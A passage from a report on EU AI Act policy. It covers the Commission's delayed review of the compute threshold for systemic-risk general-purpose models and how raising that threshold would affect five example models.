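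By February 2026 the Commission had made its review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but "de-prioritised" work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It was unclear whether the criteria would have to wait until after 2026. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months.

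The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, so enforcement began on schedule, apparently under the old threshold.

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP before adding any new capability criteria, all five models in the table would fall below it. The company with the Portuguese fine-tune would still be a provider, because it added 40% of the original compute, but it would normally have only the lighter documentation duties. The merged model would no longer be presumed to have systemic risk. The Commission could still designate any of the five, but it would have to find them and justify each decision using the existing Annex XIII criteria, most of which weren't written with a single dangerous skill in mind. A higher threshold makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the most advanced models,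 but it makes the capability criteria, which the Commission has put off, more important.
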